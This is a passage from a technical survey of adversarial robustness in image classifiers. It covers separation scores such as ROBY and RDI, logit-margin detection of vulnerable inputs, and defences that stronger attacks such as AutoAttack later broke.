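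**Checks during training.** One epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about as much computation as 150,000 forward passes, so running a full ten-step PGD test after every epoch would triple the computation needed for training. Researchers often measure accuracy on held-out images after each epoch, and a separation score can reuse those forward passes with almost no extra computation. PGD on 500 images would add about 10%, which is practical for many projects.

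Song and colleagues also propose building RDI into training, to make models more robust without adversarial training. This is riskier than using RDI as a check, because training that rewards a high RDI could well make the network's output steeper, as in the $\tanh$ example, without moving any image farther from the boundary.

For very large models, memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. A forward pass can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but a backward pass normally needs the outputs of all layers. A model that barely fits on the available hardware may therefore be able to classify images but not compute gradients. Attacking fewer images doesn't solve this, because even one image may need too much memory.

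Computing time can also limit the testing of smaller models. The *RobustSeiz* audit of four seizure detectors took about 590 hours of processor time on an ordinary desktop chip. The researchers postponed ten-step PGD because it would have taken about eight times as much processor time as their one-step attack. A separation score could have reused the detectors' ordinary runs, but researchers have validated ROBY and RDI only on images and spoken commands. Running PGD on a random tenth of the recordings would have taken less processor time than running the one-step attack on all of them.

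**Models without usable gradients.** Some models contain steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding, and others run on hardware that can't compute gradients. PGD is useless on these models, so the evaluator needs an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack. At 5,000 forward passes per image, attacking 500 images takes up to 2.5 million passes, 250 times as many as scoring the full test set. This is the largest saving that remains after sampling, but the evaluator still needs access to the feature vectors or logits to compute the scores.

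## Can separation show which individual inputs are vulnerable?

ROBY and RDI give one number for a whole model. Someone who relies on a model to sort medical images may care more about whether a tiny change to a particular image would have altered the decision. Attacking every image takes many passes through the network, but the model already computes the logits when it classifies the image. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore asked whether the logit margin can identify the vulnerable inputs. It does so fairly well in most adversarially trained models but not in a few, and only an attack reveals which models those are.

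### Distance to the boundary, one input at a time

For a single input, the natural counterpart of class separation is the distance from its feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. It already appeared in the version of the Lipschitz bound that treats the last layer separately. If the model predicts class $i$, the distance is

$$\min_{j\neq i}\frac{z_i-z_j}{\|w_i-w_j\|_q},$$

where $q$ depends on the norm in which one measures the distance. For $\ell_2$ distances, the denominator is the ordinary length of $w_i-w_j$, and for $\ell_\infty$ distances it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

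If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the distance to the nearest boundary is the logit margin divided by a constant, so the two measures rank all inputs identically. With unequal spacing, the rankings can differ because the class with the closest logit may not have the closest boundary. Suppose an image's top logit beats class B's by 2 and class C's by 3, and the top class's weight vector is 1 away from B's and 3 away from C's. The logit margin is 2, set by B, but the boundary with B is 2 away and the boundary with C is only 1 away.

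This seems to matter little in real models. When Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their measurements on 26 models with the exact distance in place of the logit margin, the rank correlation with the input margin changed by at most 0.04, and by at most 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They still prefer the logit margin because, they say, finding the minimum distance can take a second per input instead of microseconds. That is hard to believe, since the distances between weight vectors don't depend on the image. An evaluator can compute them once, and each new image then needs only one division per rival class.

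### When a threshold works

Write $d_{in}(x)$ for the input margin and $d_{out}(x)$ for the logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

$$d_{in}(x_1)\le d_{in}(x_2)\iff d_{out}(x_1)\le d_{out}(x_2).$$

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs by thresholding the logit margin. If a model is margin-consistent, then for every perturbation budget $\epsilon$ there is a threshold $\lambda$ such that the inputs vulnerable at $\epsilon$ are exactly those with a logit margin of at most $\lambda$. Conversely, if such a threshold exists for every budget, the model is margin-consistent.

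To prove this for any finite set of inputs to a margin-consistent model, we can set $\lambda$ to the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. All other vulnerable inputs have input margins no larger than this one's, so their logit margins are at most $\lambda$. All robust inputs have larger input margins, so their logit margins exceed $\lambda$.

For the converse, suppose the logit margin puts two inputs in the wrong order. Input A has an input margin of 3/255 and a logit margin of 2, while B has an input margin of 6/255 and a logit margin of 1. At a budget of 4/255, A is vulnerable and B is not. But any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B, so no threshold works. (Strictly, the converse needs an exception for inputs with exactly equal input margins, which has no practical importance.)

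The theorem nearly restates the definition, so its practical value depends on how closely real models satisfy that definition. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of input pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.75 means that the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly.

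### Results on adversarially trained models

The main test covered 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, mostly from RobustBench, all trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. To estimate the input margins of the 10,000 test images, Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, without limiting the size of the change. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary near its current point as flat and moves onto it, with a bias towards the original image.

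Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, found that FAB reliably reaches a locally closest boundary point if it runs for enough steps. A closer point may exist elsewhere, so FAB's distances are upper bounds. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left FAB out as too weak for its models. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against AutoAttack. The share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. These small differences support the totals, but they don't show that FAB ranked the individual images correctly. Scionis and colleagues' newer ensembles of smallest-change attacks would allow a stricter check.

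The table reports two measures of detection besides $\tau$. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen vulnerable input has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of robust inputs flagged when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones. Two CIFAR-10 models, trained with the MMA and DyART methods, did far worse than the rest and have their own rows.

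| Models | Number | Kendall $\tau$ | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98 | 13–33% |
| MMA model, same test | 1 | 0.28 | 67 | 83% |
| DyART model, same test | 1 | 0.43 | 83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 96–99 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 91–96 | 25–36% |

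Detection also worked at other budgets. For the two models Ngnawé and colleagues tested at several budgets, AUROC stayed between 97 and 99 as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255.

A detector with an AUROC of 96 still makes a fair number of mistakes. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 images are vulnerable, and the detector flags 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 20%. It then labels 3,200 robust images and 300 vulnerable ones safe, so about one in twelve of the images labeled safe is vulnerable. With a false-positive rate of 83%, it would label only 680 robust images safe, along with the same 300 vulnerable ones, and nearly a third of the images labeled safe would be vulnerable.

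The detector also doesn't indicate whether the model's prediction is correct. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's decision changes, so a misclassified image with a large margin counts as robust.

The input margin is also limited because it describes only the nearest boundary point. Ngnawé and colleagues note that two images equally far from the boundary may differ in how much of the space around them is unsafe. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured boundary distances along up to 50 perpendicular directions around each image and found that they grew only slowly from one direction to the next. An attacker therefore often has many nearby routes across the boundary, which neither margin reflects.

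The logit margin can also show which classes are more fragile. In a margin-consistent CIFAR-10 model, the logit margins reflected differences in vulnerability between the ten classes, and the correlation remained strong within every class. In the MMA model, the correlation varied widely from class to class, so comparing classes by their logit margins could be misleading.

### The two models that failed

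Both failures came from training methods that try to enlarge the input margins directly. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the model, then trains the model to lower its loss at that point, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

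DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, responds to a side effect of adversarial training. In a single training update, they found, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images that were already within 8/255 of it. DyART therefore gives each correctly classified image with input margin $R$ a penalty of

$$h(R)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R}\quad\text{if } R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\quad\text{otherwise},$$

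so that images close to the boundary count most and those beyond $r_0$ not at all.

Enlarging input margins during training could plausibly break margin consistency. Brooks, Davel and Mouton, in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe DyART's loss as the sum of a cross-entropy term and the margin penalty. The penalty acts on where the boundary lies, while the cross-entropy term acts on the logits of the original image, so the logit margin need not grow with the input margin. Xu and colleagues chose not to use the logit margin in training because, they warned, a larger logit margin need not mean a larger input margin.

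The mismatch must arise mostly in the feature extractor, because other comparisons rule out two simpler explanations. Architecture doesn't explain it, at least for DyART, since five other CIFAR-10 models with the same WideResNet-28-10 design had correlations between 0.73 and 0.78. Uneven spacing of the last layer's weights doesn't explain it either, since using the exact feature-space distance raised the correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45.

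But the evidence against margin-enlarging training is weak. An MMA model trained for $\ell_2$ changes had a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 96, so the method doesn't always cause the problem. Brooks and colleagues also count TRADES as a margin-enlarging method, and both TRADES models in the test had ordinary correlations of about 0.75. The two failures are worth following up, but nobody appears to have trained otherwise identical models with and without a margin penalty.

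### Learning a better margin from the features

Even in the two failed models, the feature vectors contain more information about the input margin than the logits do. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's input margin, as estimated by attack, from its feature vector. They used 5,000 training images, holding out 1,000 of them for validation. The network has five layers of 512 units and is trained to minimise squared error. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

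For the MMA model, the correlation with the input margin rose from 0.28 to 0.57, and the false-positive rate fell from 83% to 51%. For the DyART model, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.62, and the false-positive rate fell from 83% to 33%. This makes the detector more or less usable for the DyART model, but it is still poor for the MMA model, where it flags about half of all robust inputs.

The pseudo-margin still depends on attacks, because someone has to attack thousands of images to train the small network. After that, each new image takes only a single pass. An evaluator has to repeat the attacks and training for every model. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) instead trained a detector to recognise images that are easy or hard to attack in general, including on unseen models. This detector did better than measures of the models' uncertainty, especially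 at finding robust images. But it can't capture what makes an image vulnerable in one model and safe in another.

### Robust accuracy from 500 attacked images

Margin consistency also offers a way to estimate a model's robust accuracy on a large test set while attacking only a small part of it:

1. Pick 500 test images at random and estimate their input margins with an attack.
2. Find the logit-margin threshold $\lambda$ that best reproduces the robust accuracy on these 500 images.
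3. Count the images in the full test set that the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above $\lambda$.

Ngnawé and colleagues compared their estimates with AutoAttack's robust accuracy on the full test set, averaging over ten random samples. The estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points for the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 models and 1.3 points for the 13 CIFAR-100 models.

They don't compare it with the robust accuracy of the 500 attacked images alone. At a robust accuracy of 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of 4.4 points and an average error of about 1.7 points. At 30%, which is typical of the CIFAR-100 models, the average error is about 1.6 points. The logit margins of the other 9,500 images therefore improve the estimate by only a few tenths of a point. The margins would help much more in a perfectly consistent model, because 500 images would be enough to locate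 the right threshold almost exactly.

For the two inconsistent models, the method estimates robust accuracy less accurately than the plain sample does. It was off by 14.7 points for the MMA model and 11.1 for the DyART model, while the plain sample would have been off by less than 2 on average. The likely cause is that the search for $\lambda$ considers only thresholds that catch at least 80% of the vulnerable images in the sample. In these models, such a threshold also flags many robust images, so the estimated robust accuracy is too low.

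### Each model needs its own threshold

The threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable inputs at 8/255 ranged from a logit margin of 1.20 in one CIFAR-10 model to 11.04 in another, though both are ResNet-18 networks with a clean accuracy of 80% to 82%. An image with a logit margin of 5 would be classified as robust by the first model's threshold and as vulnerable by the second's. A raw logit margin therefore can't show which inputs are vulnerable until it is calibrated for the specific model, and its average over a test set is not a valid score for comparing models.

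Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, faced the same problem when they trained language and vision-language models to avoid fragile predictions. Margins varied so much between models and tasks that the paper set the cut-off as a quantile, for example the lowest quarter of margins on a validation set. A quantile removes the differences in scale, but it flags the same share of validation inputs in every model. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many inputs an attacker could flip, though it can still rank them by fragility.

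A strong correlation also doesn't suggest that a model is robust. One CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 37% had a correlation of 0.75, and another with 67% had 0.74. Robust models don't always have strong correlations, since the DyART model had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 models but the second-lowest correlation. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a model's leaderboard rank whether its logit margins are reliable.

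The only way to find out is to attack some inputs and compute the correlation. A few hundred should be enough, because Ngnawé and colleagues found that the estimated correlation changed little with sample size. But the attack must closely approximate the true input margins. FAB needs gradients, so it is of little use on models without usable gradients, where skipping the attack would save the most computation. The correlation may also change with further training, since neural collapse would remove the differences between feature vectors that encode distance.

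All of this evidence comes from adversarially trained models and ordinary test images. Ngnawé and colleagues left out standard models because practically all of their inputs are vulnerable at the usual perturbation budgets, so a detector would have nothing to distinguish. ROBY and RDI were validated mainly on standard models, so there is less evidence of how well they work on adversarially trained ones.

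### Objections and extensions from 2026

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a score read at a single point can't detect a "hidden cliff" nearby. They prove that for any logit margin and any degree of steepness, some classifier has an input where both are greater. The proof is correct, but it shows only that such inputs can exist, not that adversarially trained networks have many of them. A function can also be steep without having a decision boundary nearby.

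Their alternative compares an image $x$ with an altered version $\tilde x$ that should keep its label, and computes

$$\frac{\|z(x)-z(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\tilde x$ lies close to $x$, this ratio can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so a high value is good evidence of steepness. However, they create $\tilde x$ by flipping, cropping, distorting and partly erasing the image, and these changes usually go far beyond an attacker's budget. The ratio did prove useful for saving computation in training. Adversarially training on only the 20–30% of images with the highest values gave robust accuracy as good as or better than that of competing methods. But they did not test whether it detects vulnerable inputs in a finished model better than the logit margin does.

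*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medicine. The researchers classified 143 microscope slides into five subtypes of lung cancer and gave slides with small logit margins extra weight in training. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These look similar to the correlations of Ngnawé and colleagues, but the researchers describe them as the alignment between feature space and logits, which the last layer already links by a formula. The correlations are therefore little evidence of how far a slide can change before its diagnosis changes. Measuring that would require estimating input margins with attacks.

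*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses the logit margin for a more modest purpose, to certify images against mild changes such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression. It applies six such changes to each calibration image and records the largest resulting shift in the logits, multiplied by $\sqrt2$, the same factor as in the Lipschitz bound. None of the six changes can flip an image's decision unless its recorded value is at least as large as its logit margin. With 999 calibration images and an allowed error of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest recorded value. A new image is certified, without being altered, if its logit margin exceeds this threshold.

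There is then at most a 5% chance that an image gets a certificate and one of the six changes still flips its prediction, provided new images resemble the calibration images. The rule needs neither labels nor a Lipschitz constant, and the error stayed within the allowed level in all 84 runs. However, the 5% is a share of all images, so if only a tenth of them get a certificate, up to half of those certificates could be wrong. The guarantee also covers only the chosen changes, not the worst one an attacker could find.

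The logit margin can miss images that someone has already attacked. Ngnawé and colleagues found that nearly all the adversarial examples they made with FAB had logit margins far below the detection thresholds, but FAB searches for the nearest point on the boundary, where the logit margin is zero by definition. PGD keeps raising the loss after crossing the boundary, so its examples can end up deep inside the wrong class. When Kalita and Singh used the model's confidence in its top class to distinguish PGD-attacked images from clean ones, the AUROC was 37 at a budget of 2/255. This is worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to receive the more confident predictions. Checking whether the prediction stayed the same under the six mild changes raised the AUROC to 83, though an attacker who knows about this check can partly evade it.

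## When do the scores call a fragile model robust?

The correlations for ROBY and RDI come mainly from standard models, which were trained neither to resist attacks nor to separate their classes. An evaluator may have to judge models trained for either purpose, and the scores can be wrong for both kinds.

Adversarial training barely changes ROBY scores, so some standard models score as more robust than most adversarially trained ones. Class separation is also easy to produce on purpose. In 2019 and 2020, two teams trained networks to form tight classes that were far apart and reported about 30% robust accuracy, but almost none of that accuracy remained under AutoAttack.

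### ROBY before and after adversarial training

Chen and colleagues also trained a second version of each of their 30 models on equal numbers of ordinary images and PGD examples, then computed the $\ell_2$ ROBY score of both versions on ordinary test images. The score fell, as it should, for 29 of the 30 models, which they take as confirmation that ROBY works on defended models. Random changes would hardly ever go in the same direction so often, so the effect is very probably real.

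It is also very small. The last column of the table shows how often ROBY rates the adversarially trained model as more robust, across all 100 pairings of a standard model with an adversarially trained one on the same dataset. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Dataset | Average fall in ROBY after adversarial training | Gap between best and worst standard model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
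| CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 58% |
| MNIST | 0.043 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.064 | 0.53 | 66% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training barely changed ResNet50's ROBY score, from 0.4138 to 0.4133, and made MobileNetV2's worse, from 0.348 to 0.357. The standard ResNet101 ranked second of the 20 models at 0.2088, behind its own adversarially trained version at 0.2061 and ahead of the other nine adversarially trained models.

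We can translate these changes into changes in attack success rate (ASR) by fitting a straight line to the standard models. On CIFAR-10, a ROBY value 0.019 lower corresponds to an ASR about 2 points lower. On MNIST, a value 0.043 lower corresponds to about 3 points. Adversarial training normally lowers the ASR by far more. Croce and Hein found that an MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues kept 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3. At the same budget, PGD succeeded on 66% to 99% of images against Chen and colleagues' standard MNIST models.

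In ROBY's defence, Chen and colleagues give no attack results for their adversarially trained models, so these may have been less robust than usual. This is quite plausible on CIFAR-10, where they trained with the same odd PGD settings they used for testing. But their MNIST settings were normal, and ROBY still ranked about a third of the pairs there in the wrong order.

ROBY's rescaling could explain much of this. Adding the same amount to every pairwise value leaves ROBY unchanged, as the example with three classes on a line showed. If adversarial training tightens all classes by a similar amount, ROBY won't reflect it.

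Another possible reason is that adversarial training mainly changes how a network treats attacked images. When Chen and colleagues computed ROBY on adversarial examples, the average difference between the two versions on CIFAR-10 was 0.072, nearly four times as large. But this requires an attack, and the results are hard to interpret. For 12 of the 30 standard models, ROBY was better on adversarial examples than on ordinary images. The cluster leaping that Su and colleagues observed could produce this. ROBY groups images by predicted label, so an image that the attack has moved deep into the wrong class counts as well placed. (Some of the published values may also be copying errors. Inception V1 on CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV1 on MNIST have the same pair of scores on adversarial examples, to four decimal places.)

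### RDI before and after adversarial training

In *RDI*, Song and colleagues made the same comparison on five image datasets. They report that the RDI score was higher for "almost all" adversarially trained models than for their standard counterparts.

Su and colleagues, by contrast, had found that test images cluster less tightly in robustly trained networks. The two findings may differ because one study grouped images by true label and the other by prediction.

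However, ROBY also passed this before-and-after test on 29 of 30 models, and still did little better than guessing when the two models had different designs. An evaluator choosing between a standard ResNet and an adversarially trained DenseNet needs a score that works across designs. Song and colleagues don't discuss such comparisons, and they publish the RDI values as a chart, so readers can't calculate exactly what share of these pairs RDI orders correctly. RDI may well do better than ROBY on them, because it doesn't rescale distances within each model.

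The before-and-after test also has limited practical use, because the person who trained a model knows whether they used adversarial training. They are more likely to want to know whether it worked. The model that Gomes trained on FGSM examples would be a good test case, because it resisted FGSM but had no accuracy left under PGD. A useful score should rate such a model as fragile, but neither team tested its score on one.

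### Two models that tie at one budget

Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* examines whether the loss and gradient direction, recorded at each step of PGD, reveal how robust a model is. These records describe a different kind of geometry from class separation, despite what the title suggests.

Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and attacked each version using 20-step PGD with three random starts. The table gives the accuracies.

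| Training | Clean | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The losses of the two adversarially trained models rose along similar curves during the attack, reaching averages of 0.388 and 0.440 at the last step. Durgule contrasts this small difference with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and concludes that the loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness.

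This contrast is partly an artefact, because Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the two models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar loss curves. Curves recorded at 0.2 might have differed greatly.

The gradient directions are better evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Durgule measured how closely the gradient's direction at one step matched its direction at the next, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the start of the attack, the average was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at 0.2. Choosing the model with steadier gradients would therefore have meant choosing the less robust one. However, all of this comes from one small network design on one dataset.

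Separation scores ignore the perturbation budget. ROBY or RDI could rank the two adversarially trained models correctly, but the difference between the models' scores can't reflect both a near-tie in accuracy at one budget and a 60-point gap at the other.

### Training a network to separate its classes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples mainly on classes lying too close together in feature space. Their remedy was to add a term to the training loss that pulls each image towards its own class centre and pushes everything else apart. With $K$ classes, the term for an image $x$ of class $y$ is

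$$\lVert \varphi(x)-c_y\rVert-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\lVert \varphi(x)-c_j\rVert+\lVert c_y-c_j\rVert\Big).$$

The first distance is from the image to its class centre. The two distances in the sum are from the image to each of the other centres, and from its class centre to each of them. The network learns the centres $c_j$ during training, along with its other weights.

Averaged over all images, this comes to roughly $r-2d$, where $r$ is the average radius of a class and $d$ the average gap between centres. ROBY's pairwise values, before rescaling, average $2r-d$. The weights differ, but both formulas reward tight classes and wide gaps. Mustafa and colleagues had in effect built a separation score into training a year before ROBY. (Chen and colleagues cite the method among existing defences.)

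The paper supports the idea with a guarantee. Suppose the attacker can move an image's feature vector by at most $\lambda$. If any two images of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart in feature space, the sets of points that the attacker can reach from them don't overlap, and an attack within the budget can't succeed. But the loss widens the gaps without limiting $\lambda$. A network can lower the loss by making all its feature values ten times larger. The gaps then grow tenfold, but so does $\lambda$, because the missing stretch factor also grows tenfold.

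The experiments looked very good. Mustafa and colleagues attacked a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 0.03, which is slightly less than 8/255. They applied their loss at different depths of the network:

| Layers with the separation loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 0.0% |
| Last feature layer | 91.1% | 13.6% |
| Last two | 90.6% | 20.7% |
| Last three | 90.5% | 27.2% |

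Combining the loss with adversarial training on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7% and clean accuracy to 91.9%. The rise in clean accuracy is suspicious, because adversarial training normally lowers it.

Tianyu Pang and colleagues took a similar approach in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2020. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss fixes the class centres before training. All centres have the same length and lie as far apart as possible, which is the arrangement that neural collapse produces. The loss for an image is half the squared distance from its feature vector to the fixed centre of its class,

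$$\tfrac12\,\lVert \varphi(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2,$$

and the network assigns each new image to the nearest centre. Because the centres can't move, the network can't reduce the loss by inflating its features, as it can with the loss of Mustafa and colleagues. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would have an RDI of exactly 1.

Nobody appears to have published ROBY or RDI values for either defence. But both losses optimise for almost the same properties that the scores measure, so these networks are unlikely to score badly. They should at least score very well on RDI.

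### What stronger attacks found

Croce and Hein included both defences when they tested AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. The table compares each defence's originally published robust accuracy with its accuracy under AutoAttack. The last row shows Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which has no separation loss.

| Defence | Adversarial training too? | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
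|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | unclear | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | no | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | yes | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | yes | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The figures for the model by Mustafa and colleagues match neither version described above but are closer to the one without adversarial training, so the result doesn't show how robust the adversarially trained version was. The clean accuracies suggest which of the two Max-Mahalanobis models had adversarial training.

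Without adversarial training, the Max-Mahalanobis model had no robustness. With it, the model was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' model, but its clean accuracy was six points lower. This comparison gives no sign that the separation loss helped, though it wasn't controlled.

PGD had overestimated the robustness of the two defences for different reasons. Mustafa and colleagues had run an attack that was too short, with ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, which takes 100 steps, reduced accuracy to 8.2%, and its other version reduced it to 1.1%.

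The Max-Mahalanobis model without adversarial training is the extreme case of gradient masking mentioned earlier. One version of PGD barely lowered its accuracy, and the other defeated it completely. Separation itself can cause such masking. Suppose a network with ten classes uses the negative squared distances to the centres as its logits, and the centres lie 10 from the origin. Any two centres are then $\sqrt{222}$ apart, so an image exactly at its class centre has a logit margin of 222. The probability of each wrong class is about $10^{-97}$, which single precision rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Tightening each class and moving the classes apart can therefore improve the score and disable the attack at the same time, as with the steep $\tanh$ network.

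Even the adversarially trained version showed signs of masking. Its accuracy was 57.1% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 43.5% under the other version. For the model by Mądry and colleagues, the two results differed by only half a percentage point.

This history also affects how far one can trust the validation of ROBY and RDI. Accuracy under PGD rose steadily across four models as Mustafa and colleagues applied their separation loss to more of the network. A separation score tested on those models would probably have correlated very well with this accuracy. But a strong attack might have reduced the accuracy of all four to near zero. The ROBY and RDI papers both validated their scores with similarly weak versions of PGD.

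In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. They designed an attack for each one and substantially reduced its accuracy, in most cases to that of an undefended model. For the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, they list the choice of objective and optimisation method as the relevant themes, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that changing the attack's loss was decisive.

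One technique from their paper targets class separation directly. The attacker picks an ordinary image of another class and alters the original until its feature vector matches that image's at some inner layer. If this succeeds within the perturbation budget, the altered image's features lie in the middle of the wrong class, however wide the gap between the classes was. They mainly recommend the technique against defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

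They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. The usual reason is that the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples in the defended network, so the network never learns to resist them. Mustafa and colleagues' own results on MNIST fit this pattern. With PGD training, their network kept 39.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, while the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues kept 88.5% under the much stronger AutoAttack. (The networks differed, and Mustafa and colleagues trained with budgets of up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every pixel grey.)

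### What the defenders say

Mustafa and colleagues anticipated the charge of gradient masking. They pointed out that their network passed the usual checks:

- Attacks with many steps did more damage than FGSM.
- Attacks that used the network's own gradients did more damage than adversarial examples made on another network, which left 76.4% accuracy.
- Larger budgets lowered accuracy, eventually to zero.

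They also tried an attack that included their separation loss in its objective, and it lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%.

These checks were reasonable at the time, and a network that fails them almost certainly has masked gradients. A network that passes may still be fragile, because all three checks compare weak attacks with even weaker ones. The attack on the combined loss used the same ten short steps, so it couldn't reveal what a longer attack would find. Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding terms to an attack's objective unless necessary, and their own successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried.

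Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all 13 defences before publishing. One team didn't respond, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that nobody had yet backed up the underlying ideas with a strong enough test, not that the ideas are worthless.

Separation can be useful when it covers attacked images. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Chengzhi Mao and colleagues added a separation term to adversarial training that pulls adversarial examples towards images of their true class. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this only to 47.4%, which is 3.4 points higher than for the model by Mądry and colleagues, although other differences in training may have contributed. A score computed only from ordinary images wouldn't measure this separation.

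Most ordinary image classifiers aren't trained for separation, so these are special cases among them. But similar losses are common elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to attacks. Center loss, which inspired Mustafa and colleagues, pulls features towards their class centres, and ArcFace increases the angles between classes. Both are established methods for recognition tasks such as identifying faces, where an attacker may have a strong motive. An evaluator who meets such a network can't assume that its separation has the same cause as in the models that Chen, Song and their colleagues tested.

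### CCAR, an attempt from 2026

Researchers still try to get robustness from separation. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, describe robustness as something that emerges from a well-organised feature space. Their method reserves a block of features for each class. The ResNet-18 they used has 512 features, so with 100 classes each class gets five, and twelve are left over. During training, an image of class $y$ incurs the penalty

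$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal O_y|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal O_y}\varphi_j(x)^2,$$

where $\mathcal O_y$ is the set of features that don't belong to its class. The network thus learns to keep those features close to zero, so that images of different classes use different features. The penalty takes hardly any extra computation and needs no adversarial examples.

CCAR improves class separation. Samanta and colleagues measured the Fisher ratio, the variance between classes divided by the variance within them. On CIFAR-100, the ratio was 2.44 with CCAR and 0.77 with ordinary training.

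The Fisher ratio gives a rough estimate of RDI. If all images lie about equally far from their class centres, and all class centres about equally far from the common centre, the Fisher ratio is the square of $InterD/IntraD$. RDI would then be about −0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.36 for the one with CCAR. The true values may differ because RDI groups images by predicted label. Still, a rise of nearly 0.5 would be very large, given that the RDI of Song and colleagues' image models ranged from 0.02 to 0.73 across all datasets.

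Robustness did not improve to match. Samanta and colleagues tested three kinds of change on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. CCAR did better than ordinary training with random noise and with single-step FGSM at budgets of 2/255 to 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD, it performed "comparably to the baseline". They acknowledge that the new geometry doesn't resist attacks that take many steps. (The Fisher ratios come from CIFAR-100, but the classes were also tighter with CCAR on ImageNet-100.)

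CCAR's advantage against a one-step attack disappears over 20 steps, which suggests that CCAR makes the first gradient less useful without moving the decision boundary much farther away. The gain under random noise isn't strong evidence of adversarial robustness either, since random changes rarely point towards the boundary. The paper's introduction lists adversarial attacks among the areas where CCAR outperforms standard baselines, but FGSM is the only attack where it does.

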